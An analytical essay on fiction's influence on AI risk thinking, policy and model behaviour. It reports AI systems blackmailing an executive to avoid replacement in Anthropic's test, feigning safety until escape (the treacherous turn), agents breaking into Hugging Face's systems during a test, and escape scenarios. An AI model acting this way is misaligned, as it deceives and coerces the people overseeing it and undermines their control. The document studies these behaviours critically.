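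He also considered building rules like Asimov's into the machine. He thought rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. This is an economic argument, and whether it is right doesn't depend on Asimov's stories.

Comparing two versions of Vinge's argument gives a small test of how much it owed to fiction. The first version cites the ban on thinking machines in *Dune* as an example of a law that would fail because someone else would build the machines anyway. A magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits *Dune* and Asimov but makes the same argument about competition. It keeps the passage about novelists and their opaque wall.

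### Playing the machine in the box

Selected emails by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) record a mailing-list debate about the singularity, with posts by Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, became one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI could destroy humanity. In 2002 he turned the disagreement over confinement into a game.

The game starts from a sceptic's claim that developers could keep an AI in a sealed computer, with a text link to one person who could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI would talk that person into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the sceptic as the gatekeeper, and to pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release him. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released him.

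After these games he wrote a set of rules for future players:

- The AI player may not offer bribes or make threats outside the game, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may refuse for any reason, or for none.
- The AI player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can hand one over, and within the game it works.
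- Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and declare that it would not have worked on them. Secrecy protects the gatekeepers from ridicule, but it stops anyone else from finding out why they gave in. A gatekeeper may have heard an argument that would work on someone guarding a real machine, or he may have given way to the offer of an imaginary cure for cancer, or wanted to help publicise a danger he believed in. Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, suggested questioning the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that outsiders could judge how firm he was at the start.

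In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had played three more games after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. His total was three wins in five games. Five games are too few to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 90%, even with typical gatekeepers. His opponents were also not typical, because his stated policy at first was to play only people who advocated confinement and could not imagine being persuaded.

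Other people have since played the game and published their results. One gatekeeper described losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. A player called Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and then wrote a revised set of rules. These accounts probably overstate how often the AI wins, because people are less likely to write about a game in which the gatekeeper just says "no" for two hours.

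The game is good evidence against the claim that nobody could ever be talked into letting the AI out. A single case can refute it, and a superhuman machine would presumably be more persuasive than a human player. But the gatekeepers knew they were releasing a man who was pretending to be a computer. A guard who believed that a mistake could kill everyone might be much more stubborn. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

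He had in effect turned the contest-of-wits plot into a game for two players, thirteen years before Caleb talked to Ava in *Ex Machina*. The other player really chose to release him, but the AI's powers and its cures were fictional. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell how much the choice depended on those fictional details.

### The treacherous turn

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued against testing an AI in confinement and releasing it once its developers trust it. Suppose the AI understands its situation well and has goals that its developers would not accept. While it is weak, its best strategy is to behave as they wish, because good behaviour will get it released. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer needs to pretend. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn, and he points out that it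 might come without warning.

How much developers can learn from safety tests depends on how well a hostile AI can pretend to be harmless. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a system is secretly hostile, and a harmless system always passes their tests. If a hostile system also always passes, the chance stays at 10% even after a thousand tests. But if a hostile system gives itself away in one test out of five, its chance of passing ten separate tests is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. After ten passes, the chance that the system is hostile falls to about 1%.

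These figures are only illustrative, but they show where supporters and critics of the argument disagree. Bostrom's conclusion follows if the machine recognises every test and never slips, but ordinary testing works fairly well if the machine sometimes slips when it lies. Researchers dispute whether any present system deceives its testers even briefly.

Bostrom's argument may remind readers of Colossus, which knew about the sabotage of its missiles and kept quiet until it was ready to act. But Bostrom's machine needs no pride or resentment. Films usually just give the machine a wish to survive, while Bostrom derives that wish from the machine's other goals. A machine cannot make paper clips or prove theorems once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, provided it can plan and foresee that people might do this.

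Bostrom also looked for evidence from researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter they sent to the hundred most cited people in the field before the book came out. In it, they ask for views on progress towards intelligent machines and the effects these might have, say they will use the results for the book, and urge recipients to reply even if they think the exercise "futile or misguided". Unlike a novelist's characters, the respondents could disagree with the author, but the survey could not show whether their opinions were right.

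### Do the arguments need the stories?

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that a film's writers choose events that make a good story, so the film provides no information about how often such events would occur in reality.

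He also worried about a subtler effect. Few people believe that *The Terminator* will happen, but someone who starts from the film and then corrects it for realism will probably end up too close to it. They may drop the time travel but keep the war, and never consider possibilities that nobody has filmed. Adding detail also makes a story feel more convincing but less likely, since each detail is another thing that has to be true.

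The warning also applies to optimists, such as a researcher who expects AI to be as loyal as a robot in *Star Wars*. It applies in part to Yudkowsky's own game too, because one player makes up the machine's abilities as he goes along.

To see whether the arguments survive the warning, it helps to strip out the stories and list what is left:

1. Developers will be able to build a system that is better than people at planning, persuasion and designing machines.
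2. Its goals may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal.
4. A sufficiently capable system can tell when good behaviour will help it, and behave accordingly.

None of these statements depends on fiction for support. Evidence about real machines bears on the first, second and fourth, and the third is an argument that anyone can examine. Whether Good or Turing first met the idea in a story does not affect whether it is true.

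The statements are only possibilities, and anyone arguing for alarm has to estimate how likely they are. Fiction could influence those estimates without being cited. No records exist of past encounters with superhuman machines, so people must rely heavily on judgement, and someone who has seen many films about treacherous computers may find treachery easier to imagine. The research described so far has not tested this.

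*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) catalogues related objections from sceptics. One is that there is no clear path from current tools to "sci-fi-like horrors". Another is that a catastrophe requires a series of steps, and failure at any one would prevent it. If a disaster needs five independent steps, the chance of all five is about 3% when each has an even chance, and 59% when each has a 90% chance. The dispute is therefore mostly about the individual probabilities and whether the steps are independent, since a machine that is good at one may be good at the rest.

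Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy side firmly with those who see a danger, and sort the objections by the kind of mistake they think each makes. They answer the objection about a chain of events by saying that AI already does harm, and that a harmless system could be disastrous in the wrong hands. Both points may be true, but neither raises the probability of a treacherous turn. Their stronger argument is that safety measures could take a long time to develop, so a distant danger can still justify early work.

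The sceptics also use imaginary scenes. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss the remark that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that humanity is already investing heavily in more capable AI, which is more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Yudkowsky's warning applies to both comparisons, because each is an imagined scene that assumes its conclusion and so isn't evidence for it.

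### What working researchers read

Most AI researchers, unlike the writers discussed so far, do not argue about AI risk in public. Their expectations could come from their own experiments, their colleagues, the news or the films they saw as teenagers. For *What AI researchers read*, the only study in this literature that asked AI researchers directly about their reading, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature plays a role in six areas: choosing research topics, choosing careers, forming communities, communicating with the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together.

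Most of the six areas do not concern what researchers expect AI to do. A novel might lead someone to study computing, or give colleagues something to talk about, without making anyone fear a superior machine. The last two areas are closer to the question, because someone thinking about ethics or the future might well draw on a story's plot. But a study of twenty volunteers cannot show how common this is, and people are poor judges of what shaped their beliefs. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the study a pilot and offer the areas as a basis for further work.

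Dillon is cautious about claims that literature directly inspired scientists. In a 2022 post on an LSE blog about the impact of research, she writes that such claims are "very rare" and often turn out to be "apocryphal", or less clear-cut than they seem. She thinks literature's effects on scientists are more diffuse. That is plausible, but diffuse effects are harder to detect, so it is easier to assume they exist without evidence.

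Another approach is to search researchers' papers for fictional machines. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) chose 18 well-known robots from an online film ranking and Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame. They searched the full text of papers in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and found 121 relevant mentions in 102 papers from 1973 to 2017, fewer than three a year. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical or theoretical ones did, and most of the mentions were neutral or utopian.

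The search found fewer menacing robots than one would expect if the contest-of-wits plot guided technical research. But mentions are a poor measure of influence, because a researcher may name a robot as a joke in an introduction, or take a fear from a film and never cite it because films are not respectable sources. The search also covered only 18 fictional machines and ended five years before ChatGPT was released.

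Roboticists acknowledge fiction's influence more openly, and they mostly mention friendly machines. In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco writes that robot designers often cite *Star Wars*, Asimov's novels and Pixar films such as *Wall-E* as inspiration for their robots' looks and behavior. This fits Mubin and colleagues' finding that dystopian mentions are a minority. It also suggests that designers are more willing to credit fiction for their hopes than for their fears.

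Pintér describes a 2024 survey by Francesca Zoccarato and colleagues of 194 employees recruited through LinkedIn, many of whom did not regard science fiction as a legitimate source of ideas at work. They were not AI researchers in particular, but if researchers feel the same way, interviews and papers will understate what they have taken from science fiction.

Experts readily see fiction's influence on other people. According to Pintér, the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded in 2010 that scientists use science fiction as an "alibi". They blame it for public fears about technology, which lets them dismiss those fears without debate, but regard its effect on scientists as healthy inspiration. Pintér also reviews a 2015 exercise by David Shultz in which AI experts scored well-known AI films for realism from one to ten, and the scores were mostly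 low. Knowing that a film is unrealistic gives some protection against believing it, but doesn't prevent the effect Yudkowsky described, in which people adjust their expectations away from the film but not far enough.

Other sciences have the same gap. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, surveyed British astronomers because the well-known link between the genre and their careers rested on anecdotes. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* used interviews with fourteen people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to find out whether science fiction affects research. Both studies were partly about why people enter a field, which is easier to remember than where a belief came from. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, instead worked through the papers of Herbert Simon, one of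 the founders of AI, and concluded that literature influenced Simon's life and work. An archive can show what someone read at the time, but this one covers only Simon, whose reading was not limited to stories about machines.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

Pintér's 2026 review, which covers research published up to 2025, describes seven studies of experts or specialists, but none in which AI researchers were asked whether fiction had changed what they expect. Some researchers have begun to use fiction as material for their work. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots. It lists more than 700 works, including novels by Ursula K. Le Guin, Arthur C. Clarke and Iain Banks as well as non-fiction about AI. This shows that stories can supply situations for testing a machine, including some that an engineer might not think of. Researchers can use stories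 this way without believing that any of them will come true.

The 2025 survey of AI experts *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closest to the experiment needed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The researchers randomly gave each expert one of four texts to read, then asked follow-up questions. The first text was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the dangers of misalignment. The second was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which the researchers chose as a vivid and emotional account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction.

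The design could easily include a short story. Researchers could give some experts an argument for the treacherous turn and others a story with the same plot, and compare how likely each group then thought such a turn was. This would measure only the effect of a single reading on people who had already formed their views. Researchers could study long-term influence more easily by adding questions about films and novels to a regular survey of the field. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked researchers since 2016 how fast they expect AI to progress and how good or bad the consequences may be. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the answers from 2024. If researchers who grew up on *The Terminator* were more pessimistic than colleagues of the same age and speciality, that would be a reason to look further, but, as with the surveys of the public, it would not prove that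 the film was responsible.

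## Have these stories changed government policy and public argument about AI?

Governments keep dated drafts and memos, so it is easier to check whether a film changed a policy than whether one changed a researcher's mind. Journalists have linked two American presidents' decisions about computers to films they watched at Camp David. Judging each film's influence requires knowing what officials were doing before the president saw it.

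### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it the next night. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what followed from interviews and documents in Reagan's presidential library. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom suppressed smiles. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". After 15 months of memos and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

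Kaplan concludes that *WarGames* directly influenced policy. The think tank New America repeats the claim in *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, as does the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy, but both rely on Kaplan and so add no independent evidence.

Vessey could answer within a week because a few experts had worried about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, warned that once many people could connect to a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could break in and take whatever he wanted. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was an old friend of Ware's. He also knew that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that other countries could learn to do the same.

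The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a teenager could plausibly dial into a military computer. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware had been trying to tell officials about such weaknesses for 16 years before Reagan learned of them from the film.

The government's own papers complicate the story a little. A draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983 that describes the work as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group rewriting it first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. The main change was that the policy now covered computers. The note's author also warns colleagues that the NSA's role in the new version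 is controversial.

The timing fits Kaplan's account, although neither the note nor the draft mentions the film. Officials also had other reasons to act. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with the observation that the old distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing. In 1985 testimony, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cited an April 1984 House subcommittee report that had also called for new federal guidance. The government would probably have updated the 1977 policy eventually. The film is a good explanation for why the president took an interest that summer, and perhaps for why the rewrite covered computers.

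The directive put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sponsored a law that overrode this part of the directive.

Reagan had asked only about the break-in. The 1983 draft deals with interception and unauthorised access, and contains nothing about a computer that mistakes a game for a war and searches for launch codes. *WarGames* therefore helped to change policy on hackers, but there is no sign that it changed policy on AI.

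### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

The evidence is much thinner for Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The same day, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) that he and Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. If Biden had not already been concerned about AI, Reed added, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, a Fortune (2023) writer reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order.

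Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned about AI, and Biden's schedule supports this. The Independent reports that in the months before the order he met his science advisers twice about AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings, and pressed technology executives about what their systems could do. The White House had also published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems, in October 2022, nine months before the film opened.

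The order's contents also suggest that the film had limited influence. The order required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, which is relevant to the kind of threat the film depicts. But it also gave agencies instructions on privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) sets out, and these have little to do with an AI like the Entity. Reagan's question led to a study and then a directive, whereas Reed does not connect any provision of Biden's order to the film. The film may have made Biden more determined, but he would very probably have signed something similar without it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

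### The campaign against "killer robots"

Science fiction seems to have delayed the people raising the alarm about autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, whose survey of Americans found that the phrase "killer robots" did not increase opposition to these weapons, also studied the campaign to ban them. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events. She gives a shorter account in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

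Science fiction films made military robots famous, but also slightly ridiculous. Journalists were already comparing the robots to the Terminator in 2007. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they feared that people would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. They did not launch a joint campaign until April 2013, six years after scientists had first raised the alarm.

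In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator on the floor, and the speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view. The campaigners argued mainly about the laws of war, such as whether a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

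But they kept the name "killer robots". Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, thought it better to mention science fiction at once and then move on to the real world than to leave it as "the elephant in the room". In a separate blog post, Carpenter says the name does seem to affect press coverage of the campaign.

Carpenter may slightly overstate the campaign's restraint. Her 2016 bibliography lists two articles by its coordinator, Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The first appeared on the campaign's own website, so no newspaper editor chose its headline. The campaigners apparently wanted the attention that films bring while arguing their case on other grounds, which was sensible but hard to keep up.

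### Scenarios as arguments

Organisations that warn about AI in general also have this problem with the Terminator. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns about AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She says people imagine a powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malice.

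The institute responded by paying for different stories. It runs a competition in which teams design futures with friendly AI, and it helped set up a contest for television scripts. In one winning script, a murder unsettles the residents of a town where AI serves everyone equally. Javorsky says the institute funds this work because people cannot prevent risks, or work towards good futures, that they cannot imagine.

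Other safety advocates write frightening stories about AI themselves. "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. One of its systems, Agent-4, develops aims of its own and hides them. In one ending, the company slows down, isolates the system's copies from one another and catches it lying. In the other, it races a Chinese rival, and the machines eventually kill almost everyone. Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read this contest-of-wits story, but his remark does not show that it influenced policy.

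*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers' control, quietly gains power, and causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will happen this way. They compare the situation to a game against a very strong chess program, in which a person cannot predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win.

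Yudkowsky can reasonably defend using a fictional scenario, even though he warned in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence. Sceptics often ask how a program on a server could hurt anyone, and a coherent scenario describes one possible way. It doesn't show that this way, or any other, is likely. The chess comparison doesn't show this either, because it is based on the assumption that the machine is far superior and is playing against us, which are the two points sceptics dispute.

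A scenario with dates has an advantage over a film because readers can hold its authors to those dates. *Terminator 2* has Skynet become self-aware on 29 August 1997, and nobody thought less of the film when that didn't happen. If "AI 2027" turns out to be wrong about what AI could do in a given month, that counts against its authors' forecasting. But a vivid scenario can also harm its authors' case, because a reader who finds one step absurd may reject the whole argument, including the parts that don't depend on that step.

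### Kitzinger's alibi argument

In *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, Jenny Kitzinger (2010) argues that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming it for public fears so that they can dismiss those fears. Part of her case is that she looked for research supporting the accusation and found little strong evidence that fiction does the damage scientists and officials describe. She adds that the alibi reinforces the assumption that only scientists have a factual view of the future.

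It was not obvious that the evidence was weak, because many scholars wrote as if it were strong. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008), the working paper on Kitzinger's focus groups, gives the example of a 1999 article about the influence of popular images on public attitudes to cloning, which had not studied any members of the public. A 1998 Wellcome Trust report, which other writers often quoted as proof of fiction's influence, was more careful. It suggested that people in its focus groups mentioned *Frankenstein* as a metaphor for their concerns and were not applying the story's plot.

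In Hughes and Kitzinger's groups, some people used fiction to make fears look silly. A participant, Olive, laughed at the term "Frankenfoods" for genetically modified crops because it made her imagine monster carrots chasing people down the street. Someone who opposed the crops for ordinary reasons, such as their effect on wildlife, would first have had to deal with that image. Similarly, Melzer's slide in Geneva reminded delegates of a film before any campaigner could talk about the laws of war.

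Hughes and Kitzinger also thought that news reports, especially coverage of who was developing a technology and why, mattered more than fictional images to how people judged it. Their finding concerns crops, cloning and nanotechnology, whose developers were mostly reassuring the public. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from people who build it. Their fears are harder to dismiss as ignorance picked up from films, although films may have influenced them too.

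If Kitzinger's alibi argument is right, critics can't dismiss a fear by saying that it comes from a film. That doesn't show that the fear is justified, because a fear that comes from somewhere else can also be mistaken.

### Does resembling a film make a warning false, or true?

A warning can resemble a film and still be true, because a screenwriter's choice of subject has no effect on what machines can do. People who call a warning "just science fiction" usually mean that the resemblance makes it false. The members of Congress who smiled at Reagan's description of *WarGames*, for example, were wrong about whether such a break-in was possible.

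A warning's resemblance to a film might still be weak evidence against it. Suppose 20 of every 100 warnings about new technologies are sound, and film-makers have dramatised half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. Ten of the 50 dramatised warnings are then sound, which is still 20%, so the existence of a film makes no difference. If film-makers instead prefer unsound warnings, perhaps because they are more exciting, and have dramatised 60 of the 80, then ten of the 70 dramatised warnings are sound, or about 14%. The film would then justify slightly more suspicion, but nothing close to dismissal, and nobody knows which kind of warning film-makers prefer.

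A better version of the objection is that if a man fears AI only because he has seen *The Terminator*, his fear gives other people no reason to be afraid. But it isn't evidence that AI is safe either, so it should leave their views unchanged.

The opposite mistake is to argue that because a film foresaw one event, its other predictions are probably right too. In September 2026, after a series of warnings from people inside AI companies, the broadcaster Scott Detrow said on NPR that "we saw the movie" and that James Cameron had laid out the danger very clearly. He was partly joking and added that AI was nowhere near seizing nuclear silos, but plenty of people make the same argument seriously.

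Maynard found 169 films in which AI is central, and they imagine incompatible futures, so some of them will resemble almost anything that happens. People remember the film that matched and forget the rest. Whether an event seems to match a film also depends on which details people compare. In the same discussion, Geoff Brumfiel described the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as "sci-fi coming to life". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, and nobody had told them to. But METR, an organisation that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That is disturbing, but it is a different aim from Skynet's, which was to exterminate humanity.

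A film can be informative if its writers consulted an expert, as Lasker and Parkes consulted Ware. But the evidence then comes from the expert, so anyone who can ask Ware directly learns nothing more from the film. Reagan did roughly the right thing when he asked someone who could find out whether the plot was possible.

People warning about AI in 2026 do not always mention films themselves. In the clip that NPR played, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon argued that if there was even a tiny chance of an AI going rogue, it would be able to "utterly dominate us". It was Detrow who thought of *The Matrix*. Coxon does not estimate the probability in the clip, and even an enormous danger can be too improbable to act on, but a listener thinking about the film is unlikely to notice that gap in his argument.

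### Do the stories distract from present harms?

Isabella Hermann complains that stories about humanlike machines distract people from present harms. She thinks writers make their machines humanlike and independent because a drama needs characters, and that the trouble begins when people take the machines literally and science communicators use them to explain the real technology. Specialists in AI ethics have made the same complaint about warnings of extinction in general. An article about the debate in autumn 2026 on the Hungarian news site Qubit, *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, lists the problems they say are neglected, including discriminatory algorithms, the surveillance of workers, deepfakes, and the power of a few companies.

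The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, worries that frightened people will reject useful technology and that films reinforce stereotypes. It held four workshops with more than 150 experts for *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a joint project with a Cambridge research centre. Its press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), calls for more varied portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". It objects to the violent machines of Western stories and the sexualised robots of films such as *Ex Machina*. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) also notes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications, though it values science fiction as a warning. Public confidence is only worth securing if the technology deserves it, and more cheerful films would not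 show whether it does.

Teresa Heffernan goes further than either. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), she argues that reading fiction literally is damaging the world. She writes of the "fictional origins" of the idea that AI threatens human existence, and criticises an industry that keeps its mechanical view of the world during a climate catastrophe. But she also describes Kubrick as seduced by a story that AI scientists told him. If so, the idea passed between scientists and film-makers in both directions.

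The distraction argument holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on people who read headlines, but it could still happen inside governments. According to the Qubit article, the two concerns are logically compatible, and the practical issue is how to divide attention, research money and regulators' capacity between them.

The two presidential cases give the argument little support. Biden's order, which a film about a rogue AI supposedly prompted, dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. *WarGames* drew Reagan's attention to a weakness that already existed. Neither case shows how officials divided their time afterwards. To find out, a researcher would have to compare budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after a wave of alarm, and would still have to separate the effect of films from that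 of warnings by people like Coxon.

Critics of the 2026 warnings also suspect the companies' motives. The Qubit article points out that a company which says its product could endanger civilisation is also saying that the product is immensely important. This may attract investors and give its executives more political influence, and strict rules could hurt smaller competitors more than the company itself. Other companies have an interest in playing down the danger to avoid regulation. These suspicions are fair, but they cannot settle whether the warnings are correct, because both sides have something to gain and a warning that benefits the person giving it may still be true.

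The Qubit article also reports on interviews with 60 Hungarian university students, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students described disasters easily and in detail, and many mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror* without being asked. Most did not expect the films to come true, but used them to think through possible dangers. They described good futures briefly and vaguely, mentioning better health care, less housework and fewer dangerous jobs, and seldom discussed changes in who would own the machines or hold power over them. Many of the second group had used ChatGPT, which made AI seem less remote but did not make their hopes much more specific. Sixty students in one country can't represent the public, but the interviews suggest that if these stories displace anything, it may be discussion of what people want AI to be for.

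## Do AI systems learn to act like fictional villains?

Stories about treacherous machines may also influence real ones, because language models learn from those stories in pretraining. If much of the writing about AI shows AI systems lying and resisting shutdown, a model may learn to predict that an AI will do these things. When a company then has the model act as an AI assistant, the model could behave the way it predicts an AI would.

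In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists science fiction about rebellious AIs among the things that might lead a real AI to rebel. His other examples do not depend on such stories. An AI might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or it might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Although Amodei thinks science fiction could contribute to the danger, he objects to discussing the danger in similar terms, and complains that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

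### How a text predictor could end up playing a villain

To predict the next line of a novel, a model has to learn how different characters talk and act, whether the character is a doctor, a blackmailer, or a computer about to be switched off. Training data includes a lot of fiction. About a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction, according to an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* cited in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). Books are only part of the training data, though, and Reisner's figure does not show how many of the novels have a scheming computer in them.

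Developers use examples to train a text predictor to answer as one particular character, such as Anthropic's Claude. No set of examples covers everything. In an unfamiliar situation, they may offer little guidance, so the model's output depends more on what it learned in pretraining. If the situation resembles the opening of a thriller about an AI facing shutdown, the most probable continuation may be one in which the AI fights back.

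On this account, a model with no wish to survive could still act as if it had one, because it has learned that AI characters usually do. The practical danger is the same, since an agent that is only continuing a story can still send a threatening email.

### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, in a situation of this kind. Each model played Alex, an AI that reads and sends email for an invented company, and was told to serve American interests. The company's emails reveal that its new management no longer shares this goal, that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that Johnson is having an affair.

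The researchers arranged the scenario so that blackmailing Johnson looked like the only thing that would work, although nobody told the models to do it. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change his mind, that the chief executive is out of reach, and that anyone who took over his job would agree with him.

The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail 96 times, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80 times, and the older GPT-4o 15 times. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. With the replacement alone, Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 never did. An instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage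 reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

These rates come from a scenario that the researchers rewrote repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. They do not show how often an AI would blackmail someone at a real company, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case. The researchers also acknowledge a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act must eventually go off. The prompt put the affair and the shutdown close together, and a model that has learned how stories work may have used the affair because the prompt included it.

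Pretraining alone cannot easily explain the large differences between models. All of them learned from enormous collections of human writing, which presumably included many stories about dangerous computers, yet their rates ran from 0 to 96%. Differences in later training, or in the models' ability to see that the affair was useful, must also matter.

In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real workplace. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This difference may count against imitation, since a model simply playing a villain might be expected to play the part more freely once it had decided that nothing was real. It does not rule imitation out, because the fictional villain, like Bostrom's treacherous machine,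 also behaves well when tested. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

### Anthropic's explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining.

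They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety examples used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models were conversations without tools, so the models had seen very few examples of how an agent with access to email should behave. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public summary, the company also put a smaller model through a reduced version of its later training. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the training had been rewarding blackmail.

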